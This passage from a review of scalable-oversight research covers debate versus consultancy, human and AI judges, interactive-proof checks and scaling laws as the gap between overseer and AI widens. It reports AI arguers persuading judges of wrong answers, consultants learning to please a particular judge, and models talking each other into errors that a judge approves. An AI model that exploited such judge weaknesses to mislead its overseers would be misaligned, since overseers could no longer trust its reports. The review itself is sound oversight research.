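In the three successful pairings, the judge's labels were within 3 points of the critic's own. The critic therefore limited the results, and a better judge could have improved them only by catching the critic's mistakes. Most of those mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions, which gave the judge no objection to check. Rebuttals didn't help much either, since the judges gave the same verdict on 94–99% of solutions without them. For a developer in this position, a better critic looks more useful than a better judge, provided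 that the judge already checks what it reads. This may not hold once critics are trained to win, because these experiments measured only single verdicts.

### Whether general ability brings judging ability

No program can check a decision about which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests how well models judge this, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The judge picks the better proposal in each pair, and its score is how often it agrees with an experienced researcher.

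Ten researchers produced the reference answers. They scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and with strong confidence. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the resulting choices an estimated 77% of the time.

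The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%. The others scored between about 41% and 60%, which is within the noise around the 50% expected from guessing. They included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored only 48% at low reasoning effort.

These scores haven't risen with each generation, though they should have if general ability automatically brought good judgment. But the benchmark is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is too wide to rank the models with much confidence, and a score a few points below 50% would not be meaningfully different from 50%.

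Some of the failures also look like biases that a better protocol could remove. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the remaining 18 pairs right, far worse than guessing. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. A simple bias may have kept these models from using all the judgment they had, as can happen to a capable human judge.

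The human figure also calls for caution. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had been able to talk their judgments over and the models had not. One author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Discussion raised agreement only where researchers felt strongly confident, to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. So much of the human lead comes from the protocol and the selection of clear cases. Expertise alone did not produce it, since all ten researchers were experienced from the start.

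Agreement with experts is also an odd way to score a judge that might one day surpass them. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so a model that was right to disagree with the researchers would still lose marks. Nothing in these results suggests that this happened, and the bias towards the prompting question is a much more ordinary explanation for the disagreement.

Newer models do much better when they can test their ideas by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, read the results and design more. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so the results didn't depend on coding skill. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks differ from those in *TASTE* in several ways, including that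 a researcher who picks a bad experiment in *TasteVal* finds out and can try again. People judging proposals, or judging debates about questions whose answers nobody will ever check, don't get that correction.

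## How well human judges do, and how much they differ

Two early experiments, both published in 2022, found that debate did not help human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 194 online workers to answer two-option questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with only 90 seconds to look at each story. The workers saw either the story alone, the story with short quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, or the story with both the quotations and the writers' arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments, so adding the arguments did not help.

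Workers who took more time over each question were no more accurate either, and pilot tests with time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same results. With practice, workers' accuracy rose by about 4 points between their first ten questions and their last ten.

The writers had worked separately, so neither side answered the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and sought better judges by keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes for each verdict and could abstain. The payments at first made it worthwhile to answer at 60% confidence, and later only at 75%.

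| Confidence worth answering at | What judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | The same, plus arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | The same, plus arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either payment scheme, so picking the better half of the judges was not enough to make debate work. This may have been the wrong way to select judges, because Parrish and colleagues ranked the freelancers by how accurate they were after looking at the story, which rewards fast reading as well as skill at weighing arguments.

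### Student debaters as judges

Michael and colleagues suspect that judges who can skim a story pay little attention to people arguing about it. In their experiment, judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote. Judges could question the debaters and continue the debate for as long as they liked. Nineteen people took turns debating and judging: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers, and a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

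After every round the judge stated a probability for each answer. A leaderboard ranked judges by their average score:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops there scores −1.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The highest achievable accuracy was estimated at about 92.5%, because a few questions had doubtful answers. Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants revealed more of the story than the two debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), so the judges' advantage in debates did not come from seeing more text. The experiment had no condition in which judges saw quotations without arguments, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2022 results.

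Debate's advantage over consultancy also depended on who was arguing. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 consultants were unconvincing when they defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when GPT-4 defended the right answer and 60% when human consultants defended the wrong one.

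The judges' leaderboard scores were lower than their accuracy would suggest. They averaged −0.89 in human debates, only slightly better than declaring 50–50 at the start, and −1.24 in human consultancies, which is worse than declaring 50–50. A judge who was 84% sure in every debate and right in 84% of them would have scored about −0.75. Overconfidence explains part of the shortfall, since judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

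The researchers read through the debates that judges got wrong and tagged the causes, often with several tags for one debate. There were about 24 such debates, so each percentage they give stands for a handful of cases:

| What went wrong | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Debates (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater failed to use important evidence | 46% | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 9 |
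| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing her mind | 8% | 2 |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 2 |

Several of these are careless mistakes that a clever person could make as easily as anyone else. Requiring one more round after the opening, and after any change of mind, would address the eight debates that ended too early. Correcting all eight would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%, close to the ceiling, but some of those judges would have been wrong anyway.

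### How much of the spread was luck

Michael and colleagues report large differences between judges. The top two judged 36 debates between them and were right every time, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. But with 154 debates and 19 participants, the average is only about eight debates each, and accuracy over so few debates varies a lot by chance.

Suppose every judge had the same true accuracy of 84%. The standard deviation of their scores after *n* debates would be

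√(0.84 × 0.16 / *n*)

That is 13 percentage points for eight debates and 9 points for 18, the average number of debates for the top two judges. One judge in four would have a perfect record after eight debates, and about one in 23 would after 18.

Luck alone probably can't explain the two perfect records. If eight equally good judges had shared the 154 debates evenly, two or more of them would have finished without a mistake only about 3% of the time. But the real differences in skill seem modest. The researchers' regression, which separates judges' skill from the effect of the protocol, implies that the average judge was right in about 86% of human debates, a judge one standard deviation better in about 90%, and a judge one standard deviation worse in about 79%. So skill produces a spread of about 5 or 6 points, while luck alone would produce a spread of 9 to 13. On those figures, luck accounts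 for roughly 70% to 85% of the variance in judges' raw scores. The skill estimate comes from the same small sample, so it could be well off.

Judges differed much more when they questioned GPT-4 as a lone consultant. The same calculation puts a judge one standard deviation below average at about 52% accuracy and a judge one standard deviation above at 97%. These numbers are very rough because they rest on only 76 consultancies. A plausible reason for the difference is that a judge in a consultancy has to think of useful questions herself, whereas in a debate the opponent does much to expose a wrong answer. In feedback sessions, judges shared tricks such as asking GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, which could give away the right answer. If this explanation is right, a good protocol makes the judge's skill matter less.

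### Judges with opposed beliefs

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the answers beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had strong opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed factual claims, for instance that cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

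| | Before | After debate | Before | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The two groups started close together, and debate raised both by about 7 points. A person's general view of the pandemic was therefore a poor predictor of how well they judged particular claims about it.

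When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer in 39.5% of sessions and sceptics in 60.9%. Perhaps people who distrust official sources also distrust a chatbot that disagrees with them. If so, wariness would help a judge who hears from a single adviser, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

Consultancy also damaged the judges' calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always stating 50% confidence gives 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so after consultancy the judges did worse than if they had always stated 50%.

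Some of debate's 10-point lead over consultancy may come from differences between the judges rather than from the protocol. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges had therefore also had more practice. Their starting accuracy was only 2 points higher, which suggests that the selection did not bring in much extra knowledge, though it may still have brought in people who listen better.

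### The largest experiment

Carro and colleagues (507 participants) avoided this problem by giving each person a single session. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides over three short rounds. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that it funded exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable. People who think nobody ever built a supersonic aircraft tend to choose the false statement.

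| Protocol | People or groups | Before | After the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
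| Debate, then majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Debate did more than make people switch answers at random. In the group of 92, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. Random switching would also have raised accuracy towards 50%, because only 41.3% were right at the start, but the ratio would have been about 14 to 10. Consultancy did look like random switching, with 16 people moving to the right answer and 18 moving away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than after debate.

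The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate of debate's effect. The two discussion groups also read a debate and answered before they talked, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points. This is clearly better than chance, but poor for anyone who wants to act on the verdicts. People who started with a false general belief remained below 50% in every protocol.

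The related-question condition tested whether a corrected belief carries over. Someone who had read the debate about the 1970s then had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, about the same as on the debated question, but not significantly above chance with 89 people.

Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often. Across the debate and human-discussion groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time, and those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. At 85% confidence or above, they were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. A developer could therefore keep the confident verdicts and discard the rest, but would then have no answer on most questions. Judges who began unsure seemed to benefit more, by about 4 points, but that difference could easily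 be chance.

### Panels of human judges

The best human result in the experiment was 65.3%, from weighted voting. The researchers took people who had judged the same debate separately, put them into groups of three afterwards, and weighted each person's verdict by their stated confidence. Weighted voting beat simple majority voting by two groups out of 72.

Majority voting performed about as the jury theorem predicts. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At the pooled accuracy of 58.6%, the formula gives 62.8%, and the observed figure was 62.5%. Voting adds little at this level of accuracy, and would add less if the judges shared the same misconceptions.

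Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people discussed the question for three to ten minutes, with a researcher moderating. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with two AI models assigned to opposite sides raised accuracy by 3 points, which was not significant.

### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight AI judges:

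| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little to correct, and all of them finished far above the human judges. The small models did badly because they favoured whichever argument they read first. Even Gemma judges instructed to hold the true belief were 72% accurate when the correct side spoke first and 20% accurate when it spoke second.

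To make the comparison with people fairer, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief before the debate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved significantly on average, by 7 and 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards the false belief when given one. People with false beliefs went from 20% to 44% on the same kind of question, while the best of the large models, GPT-4o, went from 18% to 27%. But a model instructed to believe something may not resemble a person who believes it. The instructions also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, which could reasonably be read as contradicting the instruction to hold a belief.

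Rahman and colleagues found that assigned beliefs had the opposite effect. After a debate, GPT-4o judged COVID-19 claims correctly 69.8% of the time, almost the same as people. Its accuracy was 78.5% when it was given a human judge's background and opinions to imitate, which the debaters also knew.

Increasing AI panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy under any protocol. When the panel consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority gave way to the majority whether or not it was right. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-member panels that mixed different models and personas. Because these panels varied both, the experiment doesn't show which kind of variety mattered.

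### What the experiments did not measure

None of these five experiments tested the judges' intelligence. Parrish and colleagues recorded how long workers took and what strategies they reported. Nearly all of Michael and colleagues' judges had experience of competitive debate or something close to it, so there is almost nobody to compare them with. Rahman and colleagues asked about education, but their regression models predict accuracy from prior belief, experience with chatbots, and either politics or place of residence. Carro and colleagues recorded beliefs and confidence. Recchia and colleagues found a weak correlation with numeracy (0.25), which is more direct evidence about ability than anything in these five.

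Even if intelligence explained all of the real difference among the New York judges, a judge one standard deviation better would gain only about 4 or 5 points in a debate. But these were students and researchers at one university, and a group with a wider range of ability would presumably differ more. The debaters also had not trained against these judges, so the figures don't reflect any weakness that only a determined opponent would find.

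It takes a long time to identify strong judges from their records. A researcher needs about 200 debates from each judge to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time. At 11 minutes a session, the average in Rahman and colleagues' study, that is around 37 hours of judging per person. If a developer picks judges after a few dozen debates, the choice will depend mostly on luck.

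## Better protocol or better judge: comparing the gains

Finding good judges takes a lot of time, which a developer could spend improving the protocol instead. Khan and colleagues' reading experiment allows a direct comparison because it used the same 47 questions for people and an AI judge, under both consultancy and debate. The debaters and consultants, all copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the stories, but the judges couldn't. Every transcript had the same 900-word limit, so neither protocol had the advantage of a longer transcript.

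| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Human minus AI | 12 points | 24 points | 12 points | |

The worst combination is an AI judge with a consultant, at 54% accuracy. Switching to debate adds 22 points, and switching to human judges adds 24. Making both changes gives 88%, less than the 100% it would give if the gains added up. In this experiment a better protocol and a better judge are substitutes, since each adds less when the other is already in place.

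Replacing the consultant with a debate roughly halves the judge's errors, and so does replacing the AI judge with human judges, whether or not the other change has already been made. The AI judge with a consultant makes 46 errors per hundred questions. Debate cuts this to 24, human judges cut it to 22, and both together cut it to 12. Percentage points exaggerate how much less the second change helps, because accuracy can't rise much further once it is near the ceiling. People who could read the stories got 89% of such questions right, though Khan and colleagues expect that figure to be a little low for the clearer questions they chose.

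The result also depends on using consultancy as the baseline. Compared with no help, debate adds 28 points for both people and the AI judge, so there is no substitution. (The no-help figure for people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so this comparison is rougher.) Consultancy, however, adds 18 points for people and only 6 for the AI judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. In assigned consultancy, a judge that agrees that often can't score above 60%. People's advantage with consultancy probably came more from scepticism than from intelligence.

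The pattern reverses among AI judges. When Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to several models, the more capable ones were clearly better at judging debates but hardly better at judging consultancies. Debate's lead therefore grew with the strength of the judge, which makes a better protocol and a better judge complements rather than substitutes. A developer gains much more from a stronger AI judge when using debate than when using consultancy.

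Some ways of improving an AI judge that take fewer resources had smaller effects. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few worked examples of debates raised its accuracy by about 6 points, but the same examples didn't help GPT-3.5. Kenton and colleagues found no significant gain from worked examples, so the 6-point gain may not carry over to other models and tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to predict the right answer did help, but fine-tuning it to imitate human judges' reasoning made it worse.

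### What the human judges brought

The 24-point and 12-point gaps between people and the AI judge reflect much more than a difference in intelligence. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a referral-based platform, trained them, and kept 21. They selected judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without using the correct answers. The judges worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks before the final test.

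The hidden text also limits the comparison, because Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. found that debate helped AI judges much less reliably when nothing was hidden from them.

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts from the final test and tagged the causes, sometimes giving one verdict several tags. They traced 67% of the wrong debate verdicts at least partly to the honest debater choosing poor quotations, and 25% to the judge misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence. Misleading intuition played a part in 5% and faulty logic in 2%. Since judges were wrong in 12% of debates, eliminating every mistake of intuition or logic would have raised accuracy by less than one point. Perfectly attentive judges might have added three points, and better debaters could have added more than either improvement in judging.

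Consultancy relied far more on the judge than debate did. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Accuracy also varied more between judges in consultancy than in debate, as one would expect from Michael and colleagues' results.

### Stronger debaters and stronger consultants

Khan and colleagues also varied the skill of the AI systems doing the arguing. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of each argument and used a second model to pick the most convincing. They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. The chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

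1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. The version of GPT-4-Turbo that argued before the human judges had a rating of 141, against 0 for a basic Claude 2.1, so it should win about 69% of their matches.

Verdicts were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. Skill therefore helped the honest side more, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. Human judges were also less accurate with weaker debaters. But their results were very similar for two weak debaters rated 79 and −60, which suggests that people and AI judges find different arguments persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues also consider the trend ambiguous among the strongest, GPT-4-level debaters.

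With consultants, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, so choosing the most persuasive of many attempts mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. For a fixed judge, the protocol determined whether more capable AI systems made judgments more or less accurate. This matters more than the 22-point gap because AI systems will keep improving.

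### The objection to assigned consultancy

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, share Kenton and colleagues' doubts about assigned consultancy as a baseline. Beating it shows that a judge does better hearing both sides than hearing one side that is wrong half the time, but that is little evidence of which protocol is best.

They also object to judge accuracy as a measure. In open consultancy on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would be more accurate than weak judges are in most debates. That judge would provide no oversight, and the arrangement would fail as soon as the system had a reason to lie.

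Their alternative is to measure how much more reward an AI system gets for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*₍f₎)

Here *p*ₜ is the judge's probability for the right answer after the system has argued for it, and *p*₍f₎ is the judge's probability for the wrong answer after the system has argued for that one. If the judge gives the right answer 80% in the first case and the wrong answer 60% in the second, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. The system gets only slightly more reward for honesty, and this difference is what pushes it to be honest in training.

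Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and some of the stronger models arguing before it had a calculator that it lacked. They used a version of the score based on squared errors, in which 2 means that only the truth earns a reward and 0 means that a lie pays equally well:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
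| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge questions a consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate beat consultancy by at least 1.0 but beat the unaided judge by less than 0.2. Comparing it only with consultancy would make the benefit look several times larger than it was. The test was small and used a single judge model and easy problems, but Khan and colleagues' 22-point gain could be inflated for the same reason.

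### Where debate's advantage comes from

Arnesen and colleagues tested two stronger baselines on the same kind of reading question, again with the story hidden from the judge. In the first, they ran two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and averaged the judge's two verdicts. In the second, they showed the judge both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's. The consultants and debaters were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

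They also dealt with the credulous judge. An untrained GPT-4-Turbo agreed with their consultants 72% of the time, so they fine-tuned it on human verdicts from earlier experiments until its confidence was well calibrated. With this judge fixed, the results on 433 questions were:

| What the judge considered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
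| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

A second independent consultant therefore accounts for seven of debate's nine points. At most two come from the debaters' ability to answer each other, and even those may reflect training, because the debaters had trained for debate and the consultants had not. Judges were as accurate after single-turn debates, where neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign in this setting that refutation influenced the judge. This is some evidence against the theory that debate works because lies are harder to defend than to refute, though larger debaters might be better at refuting them.

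The nine-point lead is also much smaller than the 22 points that Khan and colleagues' AI judge gained from switching protocols. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the debaters were weaker, but a judge that no longer defers to whoever is speaking has less to gain from hearing an opponent.

The effect of training was more encouraging for debate. Arnesen and colleagues had the model debate copies of itself and rewarded it according to the judge's final confidence in its side, without ever telling it which answers were correct. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points. Training a consultant the same way raised its win rate from 36% to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate.

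By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as at the start. Consultants quoted about 70% less (a barely significant drop), and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, its ranking of the debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned to please one particular judge.

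### Questions, extra rounds and quotations

Khan and colleagues' human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters after each round or only read a finished transcript. AI judges did slightly worse when a model questioned the debaters.

Studies disagree on whether questioning a lone consultant helps the judge. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' test, the judge scored about the same unaided as after reading one argument, but its score fell sharply when it could ask follow-up questions. They conclude that the conversation itself made GPT-4o-mini easier to manipulate. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as a consultancy went on, perhaps because repeated questioning made them less deferential. Human judges may not follow either pattern.

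Longer debates didn't help either. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about the same, while GPT-3.5's fell after the second round, possibly because weak judges lose track of longer debates. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no difference between two turns and four, but they note that in theory extra turns help only on problems harder than school mathematics.

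Quotations made a clearer difference. In Khan and colleagues' protocols, a program checked each quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine. AI judges were less accurate without this system, since a debater defending the wrong answer could invent quotations. They were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. Parrish and colleagues' human judges also did at least as well without the arguments. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Much of debate's benefit on reading questions may therefore come from simply requiring advocates to show verified evidence.

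Another easy change is to let judges abstain when they are unsure. When the researchers discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to 94%, but this left 35% of questions undecided.

### Letting the advisers settle it

If judges gain little from watching AI systems argue, the systems could try to resolve their disagreement first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests this on 620 expert-level questions where two capable models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each of up to five turns, both models look for the source of their disagreement, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole exchange.

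| Protocol | Judge accuracy, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Judge accuracy, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always taking the better model's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges using debate were right 49.2% of the time, about what they would get by guessing between the two answers. Resolution scored 13 points higher overall, but most of the gain came from one pair of models. With the other pair, two independent consultants did better. Always following the stronger model would have beaten resolution on average, although a judge wouldn't know in advance which model that was.

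The judge hardly matters in this protocol. The models ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. A more capable judge who behaved the same way would add nothing. The danger is that two models can talk each other into a wrong answer, which the judge will then approve. The researchers assume that both models are honestly looking for the truth. The protocol may be a good way to pool the knowledge of honest models, but a developer who isn't sure the models are honest still needs a judge who can reject an answer they agree on.

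### Many small checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) leaves the verdict to a person but reduces the work she has to do to reach it. In an interactive proof, an idea from computer science, a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier of a claim by passing checks that the verifier picks at random. Suppose an AI system says that a conference timetable has no clashes. Instead of reading the whole timetable, the organiser can draw requirements at random from a complete list, ask for the relevant entries, and compare them with the records. One failure is enough to reject the claim, and each pass adds a known amount of evidence for it.

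How much evidence depends on the judge as well as the check. Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim survives a check when she does it correctly, and *c* the smallest chance that she does it correctly. Then the chance that a false claim passes is at most

1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)

and for several checks these bounds multiply. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which someone has to verify the product of two large tables of numbers. She could redo the whole multiplication, which would expose any error, but they assume she would do it correctly only 93.8% of the time. The bound on accepting a false product is then 6.2%. Or she could run five quick randomised checks, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. Each is so simple that she does it correctly about 99.2% of the time, and the bound falls to 3.3%. The price is that a correct product is less certain to be accepted,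 because it has to get through five checks instead of one. The guaranteed acceptance rate falls from 93.8% to 91.1%.

Here too, ability and protocol can substitute for each other. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, the upper bound on accepting a false product would drop to 3.4%, and a correct product would pass at least 96.6% of the time. The small checks would then have no real advantage. Greater expertise has a similar effect in Zhang and colleagues' model, but they chose the numbers for illustration and tested no human judges.

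The method also needs checks that are likely to catch an error. If a timetable has 100 requirements and the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, she would need more than 300 passes to keep the risk of accepting a clash below 5%, which is more work than reading the whole timetable three times.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations, without the formal checks, in which one AI model questioned another about its answer. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers and 67% of its right ones without any change. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer a sign of correctness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questioner may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the important points. If so, dividing the work into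 questions doesn't help a judge who doesn't know which questions to ask.

### Help for human raters

The Google DeepMind researchers behind *Human-AI Complementarity* tested protocol changes with ordinary raters on a task that AI developers actually face, which is checking the facts in a chatbot's answers. The raters judged 1,918 sentences written by Gemini:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One human rater | 75.1% |
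| Majority of human raters | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with human raters deciding the 280 sentences it was least sure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with human raters also seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the unaided raters 71.3%. The last row implies that raters who saw the evidence were right about 85% of the time, a gain of roughly 14 points on the sentences where their judgment counted.

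Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the AI assistant also showed its own verdict and confidence, raters relied on it too much and repeated its mistakes.

The benefit didn't last. As the raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that included the AI's opinion made them worse. A developer who had measured the gain with new raters and kept the same tools would have ended up with a protocol that hindered its more practised judges.

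## How success falls as the gap between judge and AI grows

Most experiments so far paired a few judges with a few AI systems. Because AI systems keep improving, developers also need to know how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this quantitatively, treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable AI system that tries to defeat it. In debate, the overseer is the judge, who wins by picking the right side.

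### Ratings, slopes and plateaus

The model uses Elo ratings, with the same formula that Khan and colleagues applied to their debaters, so only the difference between the judge's rating and the AI system's matters. The judge has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with a lead of 200 and 91% with a lead of 400. A judge who trails by 400 points wins 9% of the time.

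Engels and colleagues had AI models play both roles against one another and gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary. They then looked at how these task ratings depend on general ability. Their measure of general ability was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They assume a relationship with three stretches:

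| General ability *g* | Rating at the game |
|---|---|
| Below *g*₁ | A fixed floor |
| Between *g*₁ and *g*₂ | Floor + *m* × (*g* − *g*₁) |
| Above *g*₂ | A fixed plateau |

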